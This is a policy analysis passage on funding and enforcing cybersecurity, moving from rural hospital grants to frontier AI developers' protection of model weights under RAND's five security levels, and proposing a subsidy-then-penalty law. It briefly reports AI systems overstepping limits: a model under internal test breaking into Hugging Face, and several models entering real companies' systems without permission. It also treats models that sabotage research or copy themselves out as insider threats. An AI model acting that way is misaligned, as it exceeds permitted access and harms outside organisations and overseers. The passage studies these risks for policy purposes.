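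A state must spend its money on at least three of the purposes listed in the law. One listed purpose is technology, including software, hardware and technical help to improve cybersecurity. But no state has to choose it, and a hospital that receives money doesn't have to adopt HHS's goals or any other security measures.

The $800 million that HHS proposed in 2024 for high-needs hospitals is 1.6 percent of the rural fund. If states spent only that share on security, rural hospitals would get about as much as the Biden administration had offered them, with no payment cut afterward.

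It's hard to say how close they will come, because state plans often group cybersecurity with telehealth, data sharing and new record systems without a clear amount for security, and plans can change before the money reaches a hospital. New York's grants give some reason for doubt. When hospitals there could choose between records and security, records got nearly twice as much money, even though the state had just made security compulsory. Rural hospitals in most states don't face that pressure. However, CMS has limited how much of the fund states can use to replace record systems that already met federal standards, which may leave more for other technology.

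The law that created the fund also cut federal Medicaid spending by far more than $50 billion over ten years. A rural hospital could therefore receive a grant for new security equipment while losing the income it would need to maintain that equipment.

The fund makes it harder to argue that Congress rejected the 2024 hospital plan because of its $1.3 billion price, since Congress approved about 38 times as much the next year. Congress created the fund partly to soften the effect of the Medicaid cuts and win the votes of rural members, and the fund imposed no new duty on hospitals. The 2024 plan's payment cuts were probably a bigger obstacle than its price.

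HHS apparently dropped both the subsidies and the payment cuts from its 2026 budget, the first after Trump returned to office, and probably left them out of its 2027 budget too. That left Wyden and Warner's bill as the main attempt to revive them.

### Finding out what worked

None of these policies has yet produced good evidence about breaches. The HIPAA proposal hasn't taken effect, and the first rural awards are less than a year old. New York's full rules have been in effect for just over a year, and for most of that time hospitals there had barely begun to receive grants.

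Comparing New York's incident counts before and after the rules would be misleading. In 2023, the health department was responding to more than one hospital incident a month, but hospitals now have to report incidents they might not have disclosed before, so the count could rise even as security improved. The eight cybersecurity grants are also too few to show whether recipients suffer fewer attacks than other hospitals.

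Penetration tests would be more useful. New York hospitals already have to run one every year. The department could collect the results to see whether testers are finding fewer serious problems and whether hospitals with grants are fixing them faster. It would need to make the tests similar enough to compare, and hospitals would want the results kept confidential.

Researchers could also compare New York with neighboring states that have no such rules, which would help separate the effect of the rules from general improvement. They could isolate the effect of money in a similar way, by comparing rural hospitals in states that spend heavily on security with those in states that don't. But if HHS finalizes its rule or the House passes Cassidy's bill, hospitals in every state will eventually face similar requirements, and New York will no longer have a comparison group.

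## 2024 to 2026: security rules and public money for frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, which train AI models that are among the most capable, also hold something that attackers want and whose theft could harm outsiders. By December 2026, California law required the largest developers to publish security plans, but neither California nor the federal government required them to reach a particular level of security. Researchers had proposed spending public money on AI security, but had not proposed the hospital plan's sequence of subsidies followed by penalties.

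### What needs protecting, and from whom

The most valuable target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a thief who copies the weights needs little more than the computing power to run it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards, many of which are in the weights, according to the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The developer would have no control over the stolen copy, whereas it can cut off a customer who misuses its service.

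Weights take up terabytes of storage, which helps defenders because nobody can memorize them and copying them out of a data center takes time. Training methods are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away.

Attackers could also do harm without stealing anything, by poisoning the training data, disabling a data center, or planting a backdoor (a hidden weakness they can use later). Sella Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, points out in an essay for the think tank IFP that a backdoor meant for wartime would not reduce an AI developer's profits in peacetime. The harm from such a backdoor is an externality, like the harm to patients when a hospital is attacked.

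The attackers range from amateurs to intelligence agencies. RAND counted 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting outdated software, bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, and reading secrets from a machine's electronic emissions. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by their skill and resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group:

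| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training, software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, email protection, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Tightly restricted access to weights, constant penetration testing, two independent layers of defense |
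| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights stored on an isolated network, protection equal to that for top secret information, eight independent layers |

To build the scale, RAND asked experts how likely each group of attackers was to succeed with each of the 38 methods. It then generally put the defense against each method in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use that method.

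Change Healthcare's portal would have failed SL1, and most of HHS's essential goals for hospitals have close counterparts in the first two levels.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state agencies. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than a few dozen. A claim to have reached SL4 is therefore harder to assess than a claim to have reached SL2, because the answer depends a good deal on whose judgment one accepts.

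RAND offered its lists as guidance, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." Work has since started on turning them into standards. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, included talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a draft standard for SL5. That month NIST also issued a draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) with basic recommendations.

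### What the top level would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary standard written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that involves security staff from frontier developers. Its threat model is an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Under the draft, a developer would train its models and use them internally on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights in a more isolated "weight enclave" within a single facility, where machines could run only code that the developer had tested and signed.

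A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave would protect the weights even if other defenses failed. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the outgoing connection carries at most 1 megabyte a second. Copying them out would take at least 23 days, even if the thief used the full connection nonstop. The connection could still deliver a lot of the model's written answers, because it could carry more than 100,000 words a second.

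RAND's experts disagreed about such limits: some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The disruption would probably be worst in training, because data centers that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data. Under the draft, staff would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves by carrying it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this might make training across several sites infeasible.

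Money alone would not get a developer to SL5. The draft calls for thorough vetting of employees with access to the weights, but says it is uncertain whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a foreign state's spies. It suggests that developers may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new legal powers.

SL5 also requires chips that protect the weights from the host computer and from anyone who physically tampers with the chips. When the draft appeared in March 2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs did not account for physical attacks.

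### How long it would take and what it might cost

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The task force wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so. Developers would have to start preparing years earlier, because secure buildings and new chip designs take that long.

SL5 may be possible sooner for facilities that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is already good enough to build them. Such a facility would have few connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This is compatible with the task force's later date, since developers also need to train models and experiment on them. But the design still needs detailed engineering and a prototype,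 so building one may take longer than RAND suggests.

Cost estimates are rough. Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 data centers would require "tens of billions in funding," but does not break the figure down or price the lower levels. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reports that companies building AI data centers in the United States were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the secure facilities cost $30 billion and the companies invest $300 billion a year, the facilities would take a tenth of one year's investment. The industry could afford that, though a smaller developer might not be able to pay for its own facility.

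The loss of speed may matter more to developers than construction costs. RAND expects the upper security levels to require real sacrifices in productivity and convenience, and Nevo argues that a company that made those sacrifices alone would fall behind its competitors.

### What is known about developers' security

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have publicly promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

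Anthropic's policy was among the more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the version then in force, under which Anthropic aimed to stop most attackers, including organized criminals, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. This goal roughly matches SL3. Anthropic did not claim to stop a state that targeted it with new techniques, and it expected to need a higher standard later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically. It rewrote the policy in February 2026.

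Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have changed their plans since, and a company's actual security can be better than its promises.

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. A developer that did this would not meet SL2.

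According to the safety report, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because RAND found that most state-level intruders go undetected for years. RAND also counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing cases that involved Meta and the French developer Mistral.

OpenAI also did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, according to IAPS, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. That judgment may have been correct, but it left the government relying on a private company to assess foreign espionage.

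In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI system it was testing internally had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test had prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defenses that only keep intruders out would not have prevented this. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. They expect many of the defenses against spies to help, but their draft includes no measures designed specifically for such models.

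### What state and European laws require

A law can require a developer to publish a security plan, to let an outsider check its security, or to reach a specified level of protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a plan. Developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure the weights of unreleased models. They must follow that framework, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

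But each developer chooses its own measures, and no outside auditor has to check them. A company with better security could be fined for missing an ambitious target while one with a modest plan complies easily, which gives developers a reason to promise less. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign agency had copied its best model could therefore have no duty under that provision to report it.

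New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, at least on paper. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. "Adequate" is nearly as open to interpretation as "reasonable and appropriate" in the HIPAA Security Rule. A voluntary code of practice narrows it somewhat by asking developers to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. That is close to SL3, though the code does not use RAND's scale.

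### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration has relied on voluntary measures. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, it told agencies to create a framework that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to a new model. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

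On September 29, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers of checks:

- internal controls on models during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- outside auditors who assess them independently
- a committee of independent board members that reviews the audits and enforces repairs

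The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On December 3, administration officials and the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

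These commitments mainly concern what models do, such as whether they gain access to other systems unexpectedly. They would be useful against another incident like the one at Hugging Face. But unless the companies choose to include weight theft in their minimum standards, an auditor could approve all of these controls at a company whose weights a spy could easily copy.

| Rule | Publish a plan | Outside audit | Reach a set level of security |
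|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | No, but regulators can demand documents | No general requirement | "Adequate" protection, with no fixed level |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Companies announce a process for internal controls | Yes, of controls on models | No |

Several bills pending in November 2026 would create binding federal duties, but most also focus on what models can do. The American AI Security Act would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release and, in most cases, follow its recommendations. The agency would examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, which is a separate question from whether someone could steal it.

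The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, with fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own duties in those areas, though one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws.

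The AI Cyber Defense Act would address theft more directly by having NIST develop voluntary standards against distillation attacks, in which outsiders extract a model's capabilities, typically by training another model on its answers. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would have to start consulting companies within 180 days of enactment but would have no deadline for finishing the standards.

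The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to requiring a given level of security. Federal agencies would sort models by hazard and specify the safeguards for each level within six months. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. The proposal compares this to the rules for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens.

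### Proposals for public money

Nevo's essay proposes the most ambitious program. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund work on secure software and chips. Other agencies would share threat intelligence and technology that protects hardware from tampering. The Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot data centers and then full-scale ones, which the government would own and operate in partnership with companies. Every quarter, government teams would try to break into strategically important AI systems, and developers would have to fix critical flaws quickly.

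Most of this money would pay for research and shared facilities, whereas the 2024 hospital plan would have paid organizations to adopt existing practices. Nevo's approach makes sense for SL5, because developers can't buy technology that hasn't been finished. It would do less to make them adopt the known measures in SL2 and SL3. Nevo leaves open whether developers would eventually have to use the new tools, writing that adoption "could be required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily."

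In their IAPS report, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich also call for public money for research, through DARPA programs, small-business grants and prizes. They would combine it with a security standard for AI data centers that starts with current best practice and later rises to protection against state attackers. Governments could then require the standard in their own purchases and in export rules.

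This plan is the closer of the two to the hospital proposal, because a requirement could follow the spending. But a developer that ignored the standard would lose only government business or permission to export, so a developer that needed neither would lose nothing. Neither plan would pay developers first and penalize them later, as HHS proposed to do with hospitals.

The government may soon have other kinds of help to offer. *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, from rebuilding.tech, calls for policymakers to reduce regulatory burdens on new AI data centers and take on some of their financial risk. It also warns that the industry is underinvesting in security. If the government provides that help, it could make it conditional on security requirements set before construction begins, when secure features are cheaper to add.

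## Whether subsidies followed by penalties would work for frontier AI security

Many hospitals are short of money and nearly all of them depend on Medicare, so HHS could plan to pay them for improving cybersecurity and later penalize those that didn't. The leading AI developers are neither short of money nor dependent on Medicare. The government has other ways to pressure them, some much stronger than a Medicare cut, but it has not tied any of these to how well a developer protects its models.

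### Cash and time

Anthropic, a leading developer, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At the end of June it held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for its stock market listing. A $1 billion security program would use less than 1 percent of those holdings.

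Money may be tighter than this suggests. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and by September 30 it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. If its revenue fell, security would compete with those bills for money. The highest security level could also cost tens of billions of dollars, which might strain even a rich company. But a developer that can make commitments that large can find $1 billion for security if it wants to, whereas a rural hospital that loses money every year may not be able to find $400,000.

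Time is harder for a developer to find than money. Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). So at least one developer has accepted a significant delay for security without a subsidy. Such a delay hurts a developer mainly because competitors keep working, and a subsidy can't make up for the lost time.

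A rule that covers every leading developer can reduce the disadvantage of losing research time to security, because competitors lose time too, and this makes the adoption condition easier to meet. *AI Security Priorities* recommends baseline requirements for all developers partly for this reason. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is unwilling to slow AI development unless the whole industry does. Other developers probably feel the same way about security measures that slow their research.

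### A $1 billion program at an invented developer

Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, spread evenly across months, and needs a $1 billion security program that would reduce its expected losses from theft by $200 million. The government offers $100 million, a tenth of the cost, and threatens to delay the developer's next model by one month if it does not adopt the program.

A month's revenue is about $3.3 billion, so that is the most the delay could put at stake in the short run. The true figure is probably far lower, because customers would go on paying for the older models. The table shows how likely the developer must think enforcement is before adopting the program becomes the better choice:

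| Share of the month's revenue lost | Size of the penalty | Probability needed without the subsidy | Probability needed with the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $3.33 billion | 24% | 21% |
| 40% | $1.33 billion | 60% | 53% |
| 20% | $0.67 billion | Not enough even if certain | Not enough even if certain |

The subsidy makes little difference in any row. For the invented hospital, a $400,000 subsidy reduced the necessary probability of enforcement from 50 percent to about 17 percent. Here, if the whole month's revenue is at stake, a $100 million subsidy has the same effect as making enforcement three percentage points more likely. The cash condition doesn't change the result either, since a company of this size could pay $1 billion about as easily as $900 million.

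These figures are incomplete. Profit would fall by less than revenue, because a developer that sells less also needs less computing, which took up 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Some customers would buy the new model a month later, but those who switched to a competitor might never return, so a short delay could cost more than a month's revenue. The $1 billion also omits yearly running costs and any slowdown in research, and the slowdown could easily be the largest cost.

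The result also depends on the delay lasting exactly one month. If the government instead held the model back until the developer passed a security test, the developer could not accept the penalty and stay insecure, because its losses would grow the longer it waited. This would be close to a mandate for any developer that wants to sell new models.

### What the government could withhold

No AI developer is known to depend on the government as heavily as hospitals depend on Medicare's inpatient and outpatient payments, which make up about 13 percent of their operating revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers together supplied about 21 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, an average of roughly 4 percent each. Even if the federal government were one of them, its refusal to buy would probably hurt Anthropic less than the 2024 plan's cuts would have hurt a hospital that treats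 mostly Medicare patients.

The Pentagon has already tried something similar. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation usually reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. One court refused to suspend the label, but a judge in the other later paused it, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic's revenue still grew by almost half between the second and third quarters. Because the label was paused, this growth is weak evidence of how a full exclusion from government work would affect a developer, but it suggests that a developer with many private customers can survive a dispute with its government customers.

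Export law turned out to be much stronger. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had to shut off both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first major use of export law against AI models instead of chips.

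The government can therefore stop a developer from selling a model within hours, a far more powerful threat than a 3 percent cut in Medicare payments. But the June order was about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, not theft. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that other public models could do the same things. A developer can't prepare for a penalty if it doesn't know what it must do to avoid one. A ban on releasing models would need a published standard and a way to appeal to work as an incentive for better security.

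Anthropic says it supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe models, but its own draft bill defines that power narrowly. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, so poor protection against theft apparently would not be enough by itself. The bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which could weaken the government's strongest tool for enforcing security.

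Fines would have to be large. The ordinary maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act is $2 million a day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, while the hypothetical developer earns about $110 million a day. A full year of fines at the ordinary maximum would total $730 million, slightly less than the $800 million needed to make the developer's security program worthwhile without a subsidy.

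Liability is less promising. Someone harmed with a stolen model could in principle sue the developer for failing to protect it, but would have to show which model the attacker used and how the thief got it. Developers may never discover some thefts. The largest damages might also exceed what any company could pay. Anthropic's prospectus warns that it might be unable to insure itself against a catastrophic AI incident, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If insurers won't cover developers, they also have no financial reason to inspect developers' security. Protection from some lawsuits could still be a useful reward for developers that pass a test, an option *AI Security Priorities* lists.

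### Whether outsiders could test the result

Inspectors could check most of the measures in RAND's first three security levels. They could see whether weights are stored only on approved servers, who has access, and whether users can log in with only a password. They could also put a dummy file the size of the model's weights on the same servers and pay hackers to try to copy it out. This test could reveal a forgotten portal like the one that let attackers into Change Healthcare, even if the developer's written policy was perfect.

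The small number of frontier developers also helps. Wyden and Warner's bill requires 20 audits a year, which would reach very few hospitals but could cover every American frontier developer and the main companies that host their models.

States have begun to create a market for outside reviewers. Illinois passed the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). California's governor signed two bills in September 2026 on independent evaluators and auditors of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. These laws focus on the risks that models pose, so an auditor who can test whether a model will help make a weapon may know little about keeping spies out of a data center.

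The case against a testable standard is much stronger at the upper levels. Experts disagree about which measures would stop a leading intelligence agency, and withstanding a test by private hackers is weak evidence that a developer could keep such an agency out. Government teams could run a harder test, but they would have to avoid revealing secret methods to the developer.

The published standard for SL5, RAND's highest security level, is also only a first draft. It is written as additions to a widely used NIST catalog of security controls, which would make it easier for auditors to apply. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably detect when a skilled attacker has tampered with training data. A law could therefore require developers to isolate and screen training data, but not to catch all tampering.

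### Five to seven years

Under the 2024 budget proposal, hospitals would have faced their first cuts about four and a half years after the announcement and the full cuts two years later. If Congress passed a similar schedule for AI developers in mid-2027, penalties would begin in early 2032 and reach full size in early 2034.

A penalty in 2032 would come too late for most of what developers need to do. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that developers could reach SL3, which should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, in about a year, and SL4 in two or three years, using private money. These are rough expert estimates, but even if SL3 took twice as long, developers could put it off for years longer than necessary before facing a penalty. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for developers close to automating AI research, and note that OpenAI expected to automate it by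 2028. On the hospital schedule, the models most worth stealing might exist for several years before any penalty took effect.

A long schedule makes more sense for SL5. *AI Security Priorities* puts it at least five years away, even with help from national security agencies, and developers can't get new security features added to a chip once its design is finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also predicts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains will take years. If every measure had the same deadline, developers would therefore either have longer than they need for the easy ones or be unable to finish the hard ones in time.

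Another option is to tie requirements to what models can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes security duties that become stricter as AI grows more capable. It judged in July 2025 that no company yet met SL3. With this approach, lawmakers wouldn't have to guess how fast AI will improve. But developers couldn't plan around an unknown date, and they would have a reason to argue that their latest model fell just short of the threshold. The law could set both a capability threshold and a final date, and apply the requirement at whichever comes first.

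### Companies that hold the weights for someone else

The hospital plan would not have covered Change Healthcare, and a rule for AI developers alone could leave a similar gap. Developers rent much of their computing from other companies, so their model weights may be stored in data centers they don't own. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, according to The Indian Express.

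Spending on that scale gives a developer far more influence over its suppliers than a hospital had over Change. The developer can demand inspections and threaten to take its next contract elsewhere. But its influence is greatest before it signs, because Anthropic must pay most of these sums regardless of how much computing it uses. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also sell their own AI models, so a developer may be reluctant to show them every detail of its defenses.

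Smaller contractors can cause security failures too. During security tests, an outside company's testing environment gave Anthropic's models internet access despite instructions that forbade it, and four models then entered real companies' systems without permission. The mistake did not expose the models to theft, but it shows how much a developer can depend on a contractor to follow instructions.

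Thiergart and colleagues would have suppliers pass security requirements on to their own subcontractors. Contracts can do some of this, but the government should also directly regulate the companies that host model weights. One inspection of a large data center could then serve every developer that rents space there.

### Whether developers would believe the penalty

Since June 2026, developers have had little reason to doubt that the government can stop a release, but they have more reason to doubt that it would keep the release blocked. The Commerce Department lifted its order after 18 days of talks. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lifting the order may have been right, since Anthropic considered the reported flaw minor, but developers also learned that they can negotiate the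 length of a ban.

*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the decision, he said the work with Anthropic had strengthened American leadership in AI. Any future administration would face the same pressure. Just as hospitals could expect Congress to postpone the cuts because the poorest hospitals would suffer, AI developers can expect the government to back down because delaying the best American model might help China, or because federal agencies want to use it themselves.

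Congress has given developers little reason to expect a new penalty soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the bills in a large bipartisan AI package had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

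A moderate fee that grows automatically would be a more believable threat than an immediate ban, because the government could collect it without taking a useful model away from anyone. Nobody would have to decide on the day of a major release whether to enforce the law.

### Whether the industry has to be won over

The American Hospital Association opposed the 2024 payment cuts within two days. OpenAI, by contrast, has asked for mandatory national rules. Its chief global affairs officer, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), called for required testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and stronger cybersecurity protections, and did not ask for money in return. He wanted the rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories," and it is hard to argue that well-resourced laboratories need a subsidy.

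This weakens the political case for paying first, at least for the largest developers. If they already accept regulation, the government doesn't need subsidies to win their support. A subsidy might even lose the government votes. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Few of these voters would be pleased to see public money go to some of the world's most valuable companies.

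Still, supporting rules in general is easier than supporting a particular one. Lehane does not say which security level OpenAI would accept or what should happen to a company that falls short of it. Anthropic also wants federal rules, but its draft would override some state laws and make it hard to block a model. Both companies might well oppose a bill that delayed their releases because of weak security.

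Critics close to the White House argue that the developers want rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The criticism has some merit, because a $1 billion security program is a much heavier burden for a company with $2 billion in revenue than for one with $40 billion. OpenAI's proposal to exempt small developers answers part of the criticism, but a small company can own a model worth stealing, and an exemption would leave that model unprotected.

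### Where paying first makes sense

The case for a subsidy is much better for organizations that hold something important and can't afford to protect it:

| Organization | Short of cash? | What the government could withhold | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developers | No | Permission to use or release new models | Mandate with about a year's notice |
| Smaller developers near the frontier | Often | The same permission, or access to public computing | Subsidy, then penalty |
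| University groups with access to powerful models | Usually | Part of their federal research grants | Subsidy, then penalty |
| Small suppliers of critical parts or services | Often | Approval to supply developers | Subsidy, then penalty |
| Researchers working on new protections | Usually | Nothing useful | Research money, no penalty |

University groups resemble hospitals most closely. Many depend on federal money, and the government could hold back part of a grant as it holds back part of a hospital's yearly increase in Medicare payments. The government would have to pay for the security first, because a group with no spare money can't hire a security engineer even if its next grant is at risk.

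Research needs money but not a penalty, since it would make no sense to punish developers for not installing chips they can't buy. Once a protection works and companies can buy it, the government can add it to the standard. *AI Security Priorities* explains that companies underinvest in this work because each further layer of protection costs much more, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society.

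Subsidies followed by penalties would work least well for the largest developers and the security measures they could buy today. Under HITECH, about two thirds of the early increase in electronic records at independent hospitals would have happened without the program. The share of security improvements that would happen without subsidies would probably be higher at AI companies that already have large security teams and could lose their lead if a competitor obtained their models. Paying developers to guard weights they plan to publish also makes little sense, except before release.

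### A revised version

A better plan would put the standard, the money and the penalty dates in one law, and would count every deadline from the day the law takes effect, so that a delay in Congress could not scramble their order as it could in Wyden and Warner's hospital bill. The schedule might look like this:

| Time after enactment | Largest developers and companies that host their weights | Smaller developers, university groups and small suppliers |
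|---|---|---|
| At once | A short list of required measures takes effect as the first standard | The same list, with published rules on who qualifies for money |
| 6 months | First trial tests, with no penalty | Government pays advances |
| 12 months | Must pass a test based on SL3 | First trial tests, with no penalty |
| 24 months | Fees continue for any that fail | Must pass the same test, or smaller fees begin |
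| 36 months | Must pass a test based on SL4 | Only those with the most dangerous models must meet SL4 |

SL5 would have no date until the government confirmed that developers could buy the necessary chips and build the facilities. NIST would update the list every year. If NIST missed a deadline, the existing list would stay in force, so its delay could not postpone the penalties.

A government office would assign the security testers, because a developer that chooses its own has a reason to pick a lenient one. Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, employs three of the 12 people who wrote *AI Security Priorities*. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that the company could profit from the paper's recommendations. That does not make the recommendations wrong, but it is a good reason for the government to set the testers' fees and check their work.

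The government would pay part of the money in advance and the rest when an organization passed. Paying only for results would avoid HITECH's problem of rewarding unchecked claims, but it would repeat New York's mistake of making hospitals pay upfront. An organization would keep the advance once it passed, but would have to repay it if it failed repeatedly.

Some of the money should go toward salaries and other running costs for perhaps five years, as long as the organization passes each year. If 50 organizations received an average of $15 million each over the five years, the total would be $750 million, a little over half of what HHS wanted to spend on hospitals. The 50 and the $15 million are guesses, but they suggest the plan need not be expensive if the largest companies get nothing.

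A large developer that failed would pay a penalty of 5 percent of its revenue for each month until it passed. The hypothetical developer would owe about $167 million a month, and within five months it would have paid more than the $800 million needed to make its security program worthwhile. If it had not passed after six months, the government could ask a judge to stop it from using or releasing new models. The law would have to cover use as well as release, because otherwise a developer could keep its most powerful model for its own research, and thieves would want that model just as much.

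### Objections

The most serious problem with this plan is that a developer could pass the test and still be insecure. Once a developer knows what the testers look for, it may concentrate on that and neglect everything else. Surprise tests and yearly updates would help, but a patient intelligence agency could still find a weakness that the testers missed. Officials might then trust a certified developer more than they should. A pass at SL3 should therefore never count as evidence that a developer could stop a foreign government.

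The tests would also create a new target, because a file describing the weaknesses of every leading developer would be extremely valuable to a spy, and the government has lost secrets before. The testing office could keep each report on the developer's own isolated systems and hold only the result, but that would make it harder for the office to check the testers.

Any government power to stop a model is open to abuse. The June order came with no detailed explanation, and an administration could use the same threat against a company it disliked for other reasons. Requiring a judge's approval and publishing the standard for stopping a model would limit such abuse. These requirements would also slow the government in a real emergency, so the law might need a separate power to act for a few days without a judge.

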